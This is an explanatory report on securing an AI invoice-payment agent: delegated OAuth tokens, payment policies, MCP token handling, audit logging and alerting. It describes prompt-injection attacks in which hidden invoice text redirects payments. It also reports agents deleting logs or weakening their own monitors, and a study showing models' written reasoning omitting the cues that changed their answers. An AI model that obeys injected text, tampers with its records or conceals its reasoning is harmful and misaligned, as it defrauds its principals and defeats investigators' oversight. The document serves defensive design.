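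Ordinary OAuth permissions, called scopes, are short labels such as "draft payments". They can express "let this program read my profile" but not "pay this supplier $3,200". The standard *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a structured field for such details. Its example is a transfer of €123.50 that includes the merchant's name and bank account. The authorisation server can show these details to the user before issuing the token, and the payment system can then enforce them.

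### One payment from start to finish

At 10:00 Ana asks the agent to deal with invoice 88213, a bill for $3,200 from supplier 4417. The company's code, not the model, looks up the supplier's bank account and puts it in the authorisation request. The agent also starts a sub-agent to check whether somebody has already paid the invoice. The sub-agent only needs to read payment records, so the authorisation server exchanges the agent's token for a narrower one.

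| Field | Invoice agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (whose authority) | Ana | Ana |
| Actor (who is acting) | Invoice agent, copy 3 | Duplicate checker, started by invoice agent, copy 3 |
| Audience (where it works) | Payment system | Payment system |
| Scope | Read and draft payments | Read payments |
| Details | Invoice 88213, supplier 4417, account on file, up to $3,200 | Supplier 4417 |
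| Expiry | 10:05 | 10:01 |

The tokens show what each program may request. The payment system also needs a policy for deciding whether to carry out the request. CoSAI's sample rule for an invoice agent allows a payment if the agent and user have the right roles, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. The rule does not mention the bank account, so a payment in an approved supplier's name could go to a criminal. The manufacturer could close that gap with a policy like this:

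- The request comes from the invoice agent, acting for an accounts payable analyst, with a valid token that allows drafting.
- The supplier is on the approved list.
- The bank account matches the supplier record, and nobody has changed that account in the past 30 days.
- If the payment is at most $5,000 and the day's automatic payments stay within $40,000, the system pays. If not, an employee must approve.

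The system refuses any request that fails one of the first three conditions. The manufacturer can start with an approval threshold of zero, so that an employee releases every payment, and raise it to $5,000 only after reclassifying the agent and repeating its release checks. With the higher threshold in force, the policy would produce these decisions:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
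| Invoice agent: $3,200 to the account on file | Pay | Meets every condition |
| Invoice agent: $12,400 to the account on file | Hold for an employee | Above $5,000 |
| Invoice agent: $3,200 to an account printed on the invoice | Refuse | Account differs from the supplier record |
| Duplicate checker: $3,200 to the account on file | Refuse | Token allows reading only |

In the third case, a hidden line in the invoice has misled the agent. The agent's identity and token are valid, and it is allowed to draft payments. The payment system still rejects this one because its own code checks the account against the supplier record and finds a mismatch. If the system relied on the agent to compare the accounts, the hidden line could make the agent report a false match.

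The policy would not stop a payment if a criminal had changed the supplier record two months earlier, or if a supplier charged too much on an order a buyer had approved. Someone has to protect the supplier record and check the orders separately.

The daily total is limited because an attacker could keep each payment small. Fifty payments of $4,900 would otherwise add up to $245,000 without anyone's approval. Under the limit, an employee would have to approve the ninth. But if five copies of the agent each counted only their own payments, together they could pay out $200,000 a day without approval.

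Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their November survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe how to stop two copies of an agent from claiming the same money in a shared allowance. Before paying, the system checks the allowance and reserves the amount in one indivisible step. If a payment request times out, the system should keep the money reserved until it finds out whether the payment went through.

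Retries need care for the same reason. Payment systems can recognise a repeated request if its identifier stays the same, but Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the payment or using another tool, which can produce a new identifier. The manufacturer's code should therefore build the identifier from the supplier and invoice numbers, so the model cannot change it.

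### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with broad rights that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. If a buyer gets the invoice agent to quote another department's contract, the database receives a permitted request from the agent, even though the buyer has no right to see the contract. A supplier who uses a hidden line to get the agent to change bank details exploits it in the same way.

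Delegated permissions help when the agent answers one person, because the database can check that person's rights. South describes a harder case, in which a finance chief's agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The finance chief is allowed to see everyone's salary, but the others in the channel are not. The agent would have to limit its answer to what every reader is allowed to see, and South found no standard way to do this.

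Connectors can become confused deputies when they pass tokens on unchanged. Suppose the agent sends one of Ana's tokens to the purchasing connector, which forwards it to the payment system. If the payment system accepts tokens meant for other services, any connector that receives one of her tokens, including one controlled by an attacker, can try to make payments on her authority. The payment system may also be unable to detect that the connector was involved.

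The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids servers from passing on the tokens they receive, as its *Security Considerations* explains. The 28 July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires clients to specify which server a token is for and servers to check that they are the intended recipient. A connector that needs to call another system should exchange its token for a new one. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a service exchanges the token it received for one that works only at the next system and expires after 60 seconds.

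MCP covers the agent's access to the connector but not the connector's access to the system behind it. South noted in October 2025 that developers often wrote their own solutions for the connector's access. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a request to add token exchange to MCP for this purpose was still open in May, and every company was improvising. A company that buys a connector should ask its supplier what the connector does with incoming tokens.

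### The Asana flaw

Asana, the project management software company, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could reach their data from AI applications. On 4 June it found a bug that could have let users of the server see data from other organisations. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice to customers, in which the company attributed the problem to its own code and ruled out a hack. Projects, tasks and other items within an MCP user's permissions may have been exposed. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) adds comments and uploaded files, and reports Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers.

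UpGuard found no indication that anyone had looked at another organisation's data. The bug appears to have been present for almost five weeks, since the release. Asana took the server offline, corrected the code and notified customers on 16 June. It described the 12-day interruption as maintenance in its public status notices, which are reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). Asana also reset every connection, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), so customers had to reconnect manually.

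The result looks like a confused deputy problem, since a server with access to many customers' data could give some of it to the wrong customer. But Lyons noted in The Register that Asana's incident report did not explain the coding error, so it is unclear whether stricter token checks would have prevented the exposure. The case is mainly evidence of how much data one shared server can expose.

Asana's developer instructions for its current server do not require apps to specify which server a token is for or to request specific scopes. A company connecting an agent should specify the server anyway, as MCP now requires. The company could also have the agent use an Asana account that can open only the projects the agent needs.

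### Delegation through several agents

When one agent passes work to another, CoSAI recommends that permissions narrow at each step and never exceed those of whoever delegated the work. It also recommends limiting the number of steps. The manufacturer could let the invoice agent start the duplicate checker but forbid the duplicate checker from starting anything else.

The authorisation server is the natural place to enforce that limit, by refusing to exchange the duplicate checker's token for another. The payment system is less suitable because, under RFC 8693, it must base access decisions only on the user, the current agent and the token's other main fields. The token can name earlier agents in the chain, but only as history.

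The history may also be unreliable. An attacker who holds two genuine tokens can combine their histories into a chain of delegation that never happened. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a note to the mailing list for OAuth's developers, attributes this to the lack of separate protection for each step. A company that needs the history as evidence should have the authorisation server keep its own record of every exchange.

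Restrictions can disappear even when every token is genuine. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The company's system records this correctly but then issues a credential that simply allows sending mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver anything to anyone. To avoid this, the company has to make sure that:

actions the credentials and checks make possible ⊆ actions the approved policy allows

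The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The manufacturer would break this rule if Ana approved one payment of $3,200 but an old payment system supported only the permission "draft payments". A gateway, a checkpoint between agents and tools that checks credentials, applies policy and keeps records, would then have to enforce the missing limits.

CoSAI recommends checks at both the gateway and the final system. A forgotten script, for example, might send requests to the payment system without going through the gateway. The payment system may also have information that the gateway lacks, such as a change to the supplier's account an hour ago. South suggests that gateways can translate newer tokens into the API keys that older systems expect. This is practical, but the older system then receives only the gateway's key and cannot check Ana's rights. The company would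 have to block every other route to that system and treat the gateway as the last check.

If the gateway fails, CoSAI requires it to refuse requests from highly capable agents instead of letting them through unchecked. The manufacturer's plan for handling urgent payments by hand also has to cover gateway failures.

Cancelling permission is harder than passing it on. CoSAI recommends that cancelling one delegation also cancel everything that depends on it. Token exchange does not do this automatically, because the new token has no lasting link to the old one. If the company cancels Ana's token at 10:00:30, the duplicate checker's token still works until 10:01 unless a separate service signals the payment system to reject it.

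Short expiry times keep this gap small, and CoSAI suggests lifetimes of seconds to minutes. South adds that a credential can be limited to a set number of uses. Some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent create a more restricted token without contacting the authorisation server. This saves time but makes cancellation harder, since there may be no central record of the new token.

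Cancelling too much access can also disrupt agents that are still authorised. If several agents use the same sub-agent to look up exchange rates, withdrawing the invoice agent's authority should not stop the others from using it. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called VERA that keeps a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid.

### Roles, attributes and tasks

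The simplest way to write access rules is by role. For example, a payment system can let anything with the role "invoice agent" draft payments, and a manager can review the list of roles in minutes. But the permission is the same whether the payment is $50 or $50,000, and whether the supplier has been used for ten years or first appeared yesterday.

Attribute-based rules, such as the manufacturer's payment policy, also depend on facts about the user, the agent, the resource and the circumstances. They are much more precise, but they need accurate data. If nobody maintains the approved supplier list, the system will enforce an out-of-date one. Reviewers may also find it hard to predict how dozens of conditions will interact.

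Task-based rules give an agent access for a particular job, such as invoice 88213, and remove it when the job ends. CoSAI suggests including the agent's intent in the token, for example "process invoice". If the model fills in that field, a hidden instruction could make it enter a harmless intent while doing something else. It is safer to have ordinary code set the intent based on the button Ana pressed or the invoice she opened.

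South proposes letting users state limits in plain language, such as "help with the report, but don't open confidential files", and using AI to turn them into formal rules. Ana would find this easier than writing the rules herself, but the AI might mistranslate her words, so for payments she should also see and approve the resulting rule.

The manufacturer will probably need all three. A role sets which systems the invoice agent can use, the task limits it to one invoice, and attributes determine whether the payment can go ahead.

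None of this fully solves the problem of setting minimum permissions for steps nobody can predict, which Booth and colleagues also left open. An agent with too few permissions cannot finish its task, but if the company grants everything the agent might need, an attacker who hijacks it gets all of those permissions.

Zhou and Zhang offer a partial answer. They argue that the necessary permissions depend on which plan the agent chooses. An agent preparing a report could analyse approved records on the company's own computers, or it could retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside service. Every permission in the second plan might be necessary for that plan, but the task does not require them if the first gives an equally good report. In their notation, G is the set of permissions already granted and A(π) is the set that a plan π requires. The agent should look for a good enough plan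 for which:

A(π) ⊆ G

Zhou and Zhang suggest granting access in stages, so that an agent first gets limited permission to look around and then chooses a plan. If it needs more access, it can ask for one specific addition. An agent investigating a disputed invoice could start with read access to the supplier's orders. If it discovered that the goods had gone to another warehouse, it could request one hour's access to that warehouse's delivery records.

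They also distinguish between information that helps an agent make a permitted choice and permission to make a new one. The agent can use a trusted staff directory to work out which Alice the user meant, but it cannot treat a document as authorisation to send a copy to Bob. The rule that bank details come only from the supplier record applies the same distinction.

An agent's rules can be stricter when its work is predictable. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the rule system Progent reduced usefulness only moderately on predictable tasks but severely on open-ended ones. Strict rules are practical for the invoice agent because its work is repetitive, but they may make a general office assistant almost useless.

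### When a person has to approve

An approval threshold only helps if the employee is available and pays attention. An agent may finish a draft at night or while Ana is in a meeting. For such cases, South recommends an OpenID standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The agent asks the authorisation server for approval, and the server sends the employee a phone notification that can include the payment details. The agent works on other invoices until the answer arrives.

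Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they approve them without reviewing them. South gives the example of an analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to where it gets the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of changes within seconds, and nobody could sensibly approve each one. South concludes that frequent approval requests can make a system less safe, and recommends fixed limits on budgets and targets instead.

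This argument is reasonable, but South gives no measurements of how often tired reviewers miss a bad request. CoSAI's similar warning about approvals also rests on expert judgement. Zhou and Zhang say future tests of agents should record the number of interruptions, among other things. Companies therefore can't rely much on others' results when choosing a threshold.

If the invoice agent prepares 200 payments a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, checking them all takes an employee six hours and 40 minutes. If 40 of them are above $5,000, the threshold reduces this to an hour and 20 minutes. If one payment in 4,000 is fraudulent, an employee who checks all 200 each day will see a fraudulent one about every 20 working days. After so many sound payments, even a conscientious employee may stop looking closely.

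An attacker who learns the approval threshold can keep payments below it, so the amount should not be the only reason to ask for approval. A new supplier or an unusual number of invoices from an existing one may deserve a person's attention even when the sums are small.

Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related actions into one clear request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. The manufacturer could show Ana 30 ordinary payments on one screen and separately show any that differ from the supplier's usual pattern. It should not reuse an approval for one account on another.

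The company can also test how well its reviewers catch errors. It might plant 20 harmless test payments over three months, each with a mismatch that a careful person should notice. If reviewers approve 15 of them, the approval step provides little protection, and the company should send them fewer requests or improve the approval screen. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not when.

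### What the standards settle and what they leave open

South found that existing standards work well when one agent uses several tools inside one organisation while the user is present. The company has a single authorisation server, so it can apply the same rules everywhere and withdraw access centrally. The invoice agent mostly fits this description. The paper's lead editor had support from WorkOS, which sells identity software, but this conclusion does not depend on buying a particular product.

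The standards work less well when an agent crosses organisational boundaries, runs for days, serves several people at once or delegates to other agents. South also highlights agents that control a web browser by clicking and typing. They can use a person's open session and bypass the token checks that control programs' access to a service. If the invoice agent worked this way, the payment website might not be able to tell its clicks from Ana's. The manufacturer should therefore have the agent use the payment system's programming interface and keep it off the website.

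A year later, Zhou and Zhang found systems that write rules for a task, limit what one agent can delegate to another, check individual actions and track where data goes. For example, cryptographic tokens can prevent an agent from giving a sub-agent more permission than it has itself. Another approach keeps the credential with a separate program, which carries out only the action the user approved.

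The main difficulty identified in the survey is combining these systems without losing a restriction. Each depends on assumptions about the others, for example that a tool's description lists everything the tool does. A tool that begins sending data to an outside company can break a policy even if its name and inputs stay the same. The survey compares designs and reports no test results of its own, so it cannot show which combination works best. However, the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues show that controls at the boundaries between agents matter.

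Standards bodies have closed some of the gaps. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes MCP's July revision as a response to confused deputies and to services that accepted tokens meant for other services. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, clients must now check which authorisation server a response came from, when the response includes that information, and must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another.

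WorkOS (2026) adds that the revision deprecates a feature that let any program register itself with a server. South had criticised the feature for creating large numbers of clients that nobody could trace to an accountable company. Under the replacement, each client publishes a description of itself for servers to check. But authorisation remains optional in MCP, so a connector can follow the protocol and still let anyone in. A company therefore has to require authorisation before it approves a connector.

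RFC 8693 and RFC 9396 have been through public review, and companies can use them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes them, also hosts several newer proposals. One of these, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), argues that existing standards lack a single consistent way to record who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. The proposal would supply one, but it was an individual's draft, and the April version expired on 1 November.

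Another draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), proposes a way for a payment system to tell an agent exactly which details are missing from its request, so that the agent can submit a corrected one. The authorisation server must still decide whether to grant the corrected request. Otherwise, an agent could use the error message to get more access.

Neither draft would settle how to compare two detailed requests. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that permission to write includes permission to read in some systems but not in others, so no general rule can determine which request is broader. The manufacturer's engineers have to write that comparison for each system before a sub-agent's token can safely be narrower than its parent's. If a supplier's agent is involved, the two companies have to agree on what each permission means.

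## Recording what AI systems do

A criminal might alter a supplier's record and receive a payment months later. The manufacturer may learn of the theft only when the real supplier asks for its money. An investigator then has to work out what happened from records the manufacturer's systems made at the time.

### What the record has to show

For each action an agent takes, the investigator needs to know:

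- which agent acted, and which running copy of it
- for whom it acted
- which permission allowed the action
- what text the model had received
- which tool the agent used, and with what details
- what changed as a result

Ordinary logging rules cover only some of this. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memo from the US budget office, requires federal agencies to log the identity behind each operation, the data it touched and any change in privileges. It does not require them to log the person an agent acted for or the text a model read.

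The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) comes closer. Its list of log fields, which the coalition presents as partial, includes the prompt, the output, the retrieved documents and the tool calls. But it has a single identity field, for either a user or a machine, so a company that copied the list could record Ana or the invoice agent but not both. The list also lacks fields for the permission and the effect.

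### Where the evidence comes from

No single system can answer all six questions.

| Source | What it shows best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Model version, the text sent and the text returned | Whether a requested action took place |
| Agent software | The order of steps, retries, retrieved documents, local tools | Anything that faulty or compromised agent code leaves out |
| Gateway | Which tool calls it allowed or refused, and under which credential | Calls that bypass it |
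| Identity provider | Who signed in, which tokens it issued and for whom | What the agent did with a token |
| Target system, such as the payment system | What changed | Why the agent asked for the change |
| Host and network | Programs started, files opened, unexpected connections | The meaning of encrypted traffic |

Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, warns that a gateway can record only the traffic that passes through it, and that planning, retrieval and local tools need their own records. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway, so the warning goes against its commercial interest. Companies may be tempted to rely on the gateway because it is easy to install once for every agent.

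The target system's log is valuable because the agent does not write it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends checking an agent's account of its actions against the target system's log. The article also criticises US guidance from October for listing the model, the agent software, the host and the network as places to monitor but leaving out identity systems. That would be a serious omission for the invoice agent, because only the authorisation server records which tokens it issued on Ana's authority.

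### Joining the records with a trace

The six logs are useful only if someone can tell which entries belong to the same invoice. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, solves this with traces. A trace covers one job, and each operation within it is a span. Every span carries the trace's identifier, its own identifier and the identifier of the span that started it. When one program calls another, it passes these identifiers in the request, and the second program copies the trace identifier into its records.

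The project also defines standard field names for generative AI. The fields below appear in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| What the investigator needs | Standard field |
|---|---|
| Kind of operation | `gen_ai.operation.name`, with values such as `invoke_agent`, `chat`, `retrieval` and `execute_tool` |
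| Agent and version | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` |
| Session | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Model requested, and model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Collection of documents searched | `gen_ai.data_source.id` |
| Text sent and returned | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` |
| Person the agent acts for, and permission used | None in these two documents |

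The manufacturer therefore has to add its own fields for the person and the permission. It should record the token's identifier, never the token itself, because anyone who read the log could use a logged token until it expired.

These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for them, and Wang dates the move to June 2026. On 21 August the repository still labelled them "Development" and had no official release. Support also varies by supplier. In May, Greptime (2026), which sells a database for telemetry, rated the add-on for OpenAI's models the most mature and said that community libraries covered Anthropic and AWS Bedrock.

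OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing add-ons to keep producing the older fields unless a user opts in to the latest ones. Two agents in the same company may therefore use different names for the same field, so a search for one name will miss records that use the other. The manufacturer should choose one version of the fields, record it in the agent registry and test its searches whenever it upgrades.

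A trace identifier is also easy to forge, since it is only a number in a request. An attacker who controls one agent could attach another job's identifier to a payment. An investigator should check that the token's identifier, the invoice number and the time also agree before treating two records as parts of the same job.

### One invoice from email to draft payment

Invoice 88213 arrives during the night, when the agent works under its own authority. At 10:00 Ana asks the agent to deal with it. This produces two traces, and the second links to the first.

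| Time | Record | Written by | Acting for | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:10 | Email received | Mail system | | Message number, sender, hash of the attached invoice |
| 02:15:00 | `invoke_agent` | Agent software | The company | Invoice agent, version, copy 1 |
| 02:15:02 | `execute_tool`, read mail | Gateway | The company | Same message number and hash |
| 02:15:04 | `chat` | Agent software | The company | Model version, invoice text as the model received it, output |
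| 10:00:00 | `invoke_agent` | Agent software | Ana | Invoice agent, copy 3, link to the first trace |
| 10:00:01 | Supplier lookup | Purchasing database | Ana | Supplier 4417, account on file, date it last changed |
| 10:00:02 | Token issued | Authorisation server | Ana | Token identifier, invoice agent as actor, limit of $3,200 |
| 10:00:04 | `invoke_agent`, duplicate checker | Agent software | Ana, through the invoice agent | No earlier payment found |
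| 10:00:06 | `execute_tool`, draft payment | Gateway | Ana | Token identifier, request allowed |
| 10:00:06 | Draft created | Payment system | Ana | Draft number, $3,200, account on file |

The mail system wrote the first row before any trace existed, so the message number links that row to the others. If an employee releases the payment that afternoon, the payment system should store the second trace's identifier with the draft. Otherwise, the approval won't be linked to the earlier records.

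Suppose the payment system had refused the draft because the draft named an account printed on the invoice. Without the actor field, the investigator might suspect Ana, or a thief with her password, and suspend her account while the agent kept reading emails from the same sender. If the log named the agent but not Ana, the investigator would not know who asked the agent to make the request or whether that person had the right to ask.

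If the retrieved text is lost, the investigator can see that the agent used the wrong account, but cannot tell whether a hidden instruction, a misread number or a programming error was to blame. Repeating the job may not help because the model's output varies, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping the raw output. The email may still be in the mailbox, but someone may have deleted it. A picture of the invoice would not show white text on a white page, so the record has to contain the text that the company's software extracted and gave to the model. If that text includes a hidden instruction, the investigator can search every other invoice for the same sentence.

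### Full text, summaries and samples

A company that keeps OpenTelemetry's default settings will probably have no record of prompts, outputs or standing instructions. Those fields are opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that prompts and outputs are likely to contain personal data. The default is sensible for a tool that engineers mostly use to find slow or broken software, but it leaves out the evidence that matters most when investigating a prompt injection.

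Summaries take less space and reveal less, but a person or model has to decide what matters before anyone knows there has been an attack. A model that summarises invoice 88213 as "bill for machine parts, $3,200" leaves out the hidden line. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes the US cybersecurity agency's August guide to logging, which warns about summaries that "fall apart" when an analyst investigates. The guide also treats AI output as derived data and advises agencies to preserve its link to the original record. Truncating long prompts is just as risky, because an attacker can put the instruction on the last page.

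Sampling means keeping only some traces. A company that randomly keeps 10% of them has a one in ten chance of keeping the trace of a particular fraudulent payment. If an attack took five jobs, each sampled independently, the company would have a 41% chance of keeping at least one of the five traces and a 1 in 100,000 chance of keeping them all. Some systems wait until a trace is complete and keep it if it contains an error, but a successful fraud often produces no error.

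The manufacturer should therefore keep everything for the invoice agent. For a lunch-menu chatbot, the company could log each call and keep the text of only one conversation in a hundred.

### How much storage this takes

The estimate below assumes 4 bytes of text per token (the short pieces of text that models process), 250 working days a year, and no compression, attachments or backup copies. The second column covers coding agents for 500 developers, which is a much heavier use.

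| | Invoice agent | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls a day | 1,000 (200 invoices, 5 calls each) | 100,000 (200 per developer) |
| Tokens per call | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Text per day | 40 MB | 40 GB |
| Text per year | 10 GB | 10 TB |

The invoice agent's other records add only 2 GB a year, at 20 records of 2 KB for each invoice. The whole 12 GB would fit on a cheap memory stick, so storage cost is no reason to drop the invoice text.

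The coding agents' logs cost more to store, particularly if the company pays a log platform by the gigabyte. Much of the text is repeated, because an agent typically resends the whole conversation with each call. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 tokens are new each time, storing every passage once and referring to it by its hash cuts 10 TB to about 200 GB. The same method works for tool descriptions, since the manufacturer already stores a hash of each.

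### How long to keep it

An OMB memo requires federal agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Analysts can use searchable logs immediately, but someone may first have to move retrievable logs out of an archive. The memo is not quite consistent, because the maturity level that agencies must reach within 320 days of the guide's release requires only three months of searchable logs. The memo replaced a 2021 policy that required "vast quantities" of logs, which had proved impractical for most agencies.

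Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) reports that the new guide states that keeping logs is not enough if analysts cannot search the right ones in time, and that keeping everything in expensive storage is often unsustainable.

The rule does not bind the manufacturer, which can base its retention period on how long an incident might go unnoticed. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026), who leads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with incidents, recommends checking that retention covers the average time to detection, starting with the most important systems. The average is too short, though, because the records of any incident that took longer to detect would already be gone. TechRadar reports that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days,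 and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach involving Gemini.

In the manufacturer's case, a criminal might change the supplier record two months before the payment, and the supplier might not complain until three months after it. The evidence would then be five months old. Keeping logs for a year covers that delay and probably the annual audit too.

### Privacy and access to the logs

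The same records can harm the people in them. An invoice from a self-employed electrician contains a name, a home address and a bank account. Buyers' questions to the agent reveal what they were working on and perhaps what they did not know. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary, so possible future usefulness is a poor reason to store every prompt indefinitely. According to MeriTalk, participants in a May NIST workshop on AI incidents also identified a conflict between preserving prompts and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

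Removing personal data before storage can destroy evidence, because a bank account number is both personal data and the best evidence of a redirected payment. The manufacturer can instead replace the number with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a secret key. An investigator can then see whether two records contain the same account without reading the number. An ordinary hash would not protect the number, because someone could hash every possible account number and look for a match.

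The company can also set separate retention periods, such as a year for the trace and six months for the text, and keep both for longer once an investigation starts. Six months would have been just long enough to preserve the text in the five-month case.

Logs can give people access they would not otherwise have. The invoice agent reads every supplier contract, so anyone who can read its prompts can read the contracts too. Analysts need only the trace for most alerts. They could request the text for a named case, with a second person's approval and access that expires automatically. OMB includes this just-in-time access in the highest level of its maturity model. The manufacturer should also log who reads the logs. It should tell employees that it records their conversations with the agent, and promise not to use the recordings to judge their performance.

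An attack stored in a log is still dangerous if an AI system reads it. The hidden line that misled the invoice agent could also mislead an agent that helps analysts search old prompts. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may target AI tools used for forensic analysis and suggests running these tools in isolated environments.

### Keeping the agent away from its own record

An agent that can edit its own record can remove evidence of what it did. An attacker might use a hidden instruction to make the invoice agent change an account and then delete the trace. Records can also be lost without an attacker. An agent instructed to free disk space may delete old logs because they are the easiest thing to remove. TechRadar reports that agents have weakened their own monitors.

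The agent's software still has to report its steps, because no other system can record some of them. The manufacturer can give the software a credential that lets it add records to a separate collector but not read, change or delete them. The model itself should have no tool that can access the log. A hijacked agent could still add false entries, so the gateway and the payment system should record the same actions independently.

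Administrators and intruders can alter logs too. One protection is to chain the records together with hashes. If H is the hash function, the system computes a value for each record from the record itself and the value before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Changing an old record changes every later value in the chain. But someone who controls the whole store could recompute the chain or cut off its end, so the company should copy the latest value every few minutes to a system with different administrators. Comparing the chain with that copy reveals any later change to the records it covers. It cannot reveal whether a record was true when the agent's software wrote it or whether the software left something out.

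Comparing daily counts catches some omissions from the log. If the payment system has 200 drafts from the agent and the log has traces for 197, someone should find out why the other three have no trace.

Hash chains make it harder to delete personal data when the company has to erase it. To allow for this, the company can encrypt the text of each invoice with a separate key and put only the encrypted version in the chain. Destroying a key then makes that invoice's text unreadable and leaves the chain intact. Lawyers should confirm that this satisfies the relevant law.

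The company also has to decide what the agent does when logging fails. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October guidance for organisations that train and test highly capable agents calls for shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, and for a check that logging works before a restart. The manufacturer could similarly let the agent store records locally for five minutes, then stop it from drafting new payments until the collector works again.

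### What a model's stated reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, though this text may not accurately explain the action. It can still help an investigator. If the invoice agent's model writes that the supplier has changed banks and that it will use the new account, the investigator knows to check the claimed change.

The absence of such a sentence proves much less. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and the questions were very different from invoices, so the percentages may not apply to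 a current agent. But the study shows that text can change what a model does without appearing in its reasoning.

The investigator can use the same method, running the recorded job in a test environment 50 times with the hidden line and 50 times without it. If the agent picks the wrong account in 30 of the runs with the line and none of the runs without it, the line almost certainly caused the error, regardless of the agent's stated reasoning. This test requires the recorded text and the same model version.

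Some suppliers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's agent records do not expose private reasoning either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists "reasoning-layer telemetry" among the technical priorities from the NIST workshop, because ordinary monitoring may miss prompt injection. Records of reasoning would give investigators leads, but the payment system's log is better evidence of what the agent did.

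### Records that suppliers hold

The manufacturer can log everything it sends to and receives from a model it reaches over the internet. It cannot see the supplier's added instructions or filters, or a change to the model if the name stays the same. If the manufacturer buys a finished invoice agent, the supplier may hold almost the whole trace, leaving the manufacturer with only the logs of its own mail, identity and payment systems.

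Saul reports that customers often lack prompt logs, model version histories and agent traces, and that evidence must be collected before an incident to be available afterwards. Saul gives no figures, and Amazon sells logging services, but the second point is hard to dispute. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the NIST workshop wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notification and commitments to provide evidence.

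For the manufacturer, a useful clause would specify:

- which records the supplier keeps, including the actor, the person it acted for and the retrieved text
- a retention period at least as long as the manufacturer's own
- how many hours the supplier has to deliver records after a request
- identifiers that match the manufacturer's traces
- notice before the supplier changes or retires a model
- which of the supplier's staff can read the text

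Before signing with a supplier, the manufacturer should ask it for the complete record of one test invoice. A supplier that takes three weeks to find the record would be too slow to help much during a fraud.

Official guidance on logging has not yet been updated for AI. NIST published its guide to log management, SP 800-92, in September 2006 and a draft revision in October 2023. According to NIST's *Log Management*, the revision covers only planning, not how to implement logging technology or use the data. NIST's report on the May workshop, IR 8621, proposes examining how logging should change for AI. That work could lead to an update of SP 800-92 or to additional resources covering telemetry, events in a model's life cycle, the origin of data and forensic evidence. MeriTalk notes that the plan sets no deadlines, so a company deploying agents today has to choose its own log fields and retention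 periods.

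## Detecting attacks and agent errors

Analysts cannot read every agent trace, so the security operations centre (SOC) uses software to test each new record, or group of related records, against conditions that suggest an attack or a fault. If a condition is met, the software raises an alert, and an analyst either closes it or starts an investigation.

### Four ways to raise an alert

The simplest method is a fixed rule that triggers an alert when something happens that never should. The registry lists three tools for the invoice agent, so a request for a fourth should trigger an alert, as should a connection from the agent's server to a website it has never contacted. The gateway should refuse the unlisted tool, but analysts should still get an alert because something prompted the request. They can see immediately why a rule fired, and false alarms are rare if the agent's job is narrow.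 Rules also take little computing power, although someone has to update them whenever the agent gets a new tool. They mostly miss harmful uses of permitted tools, such as a payment to a supplier's bank account that a criminal changed two months ago.

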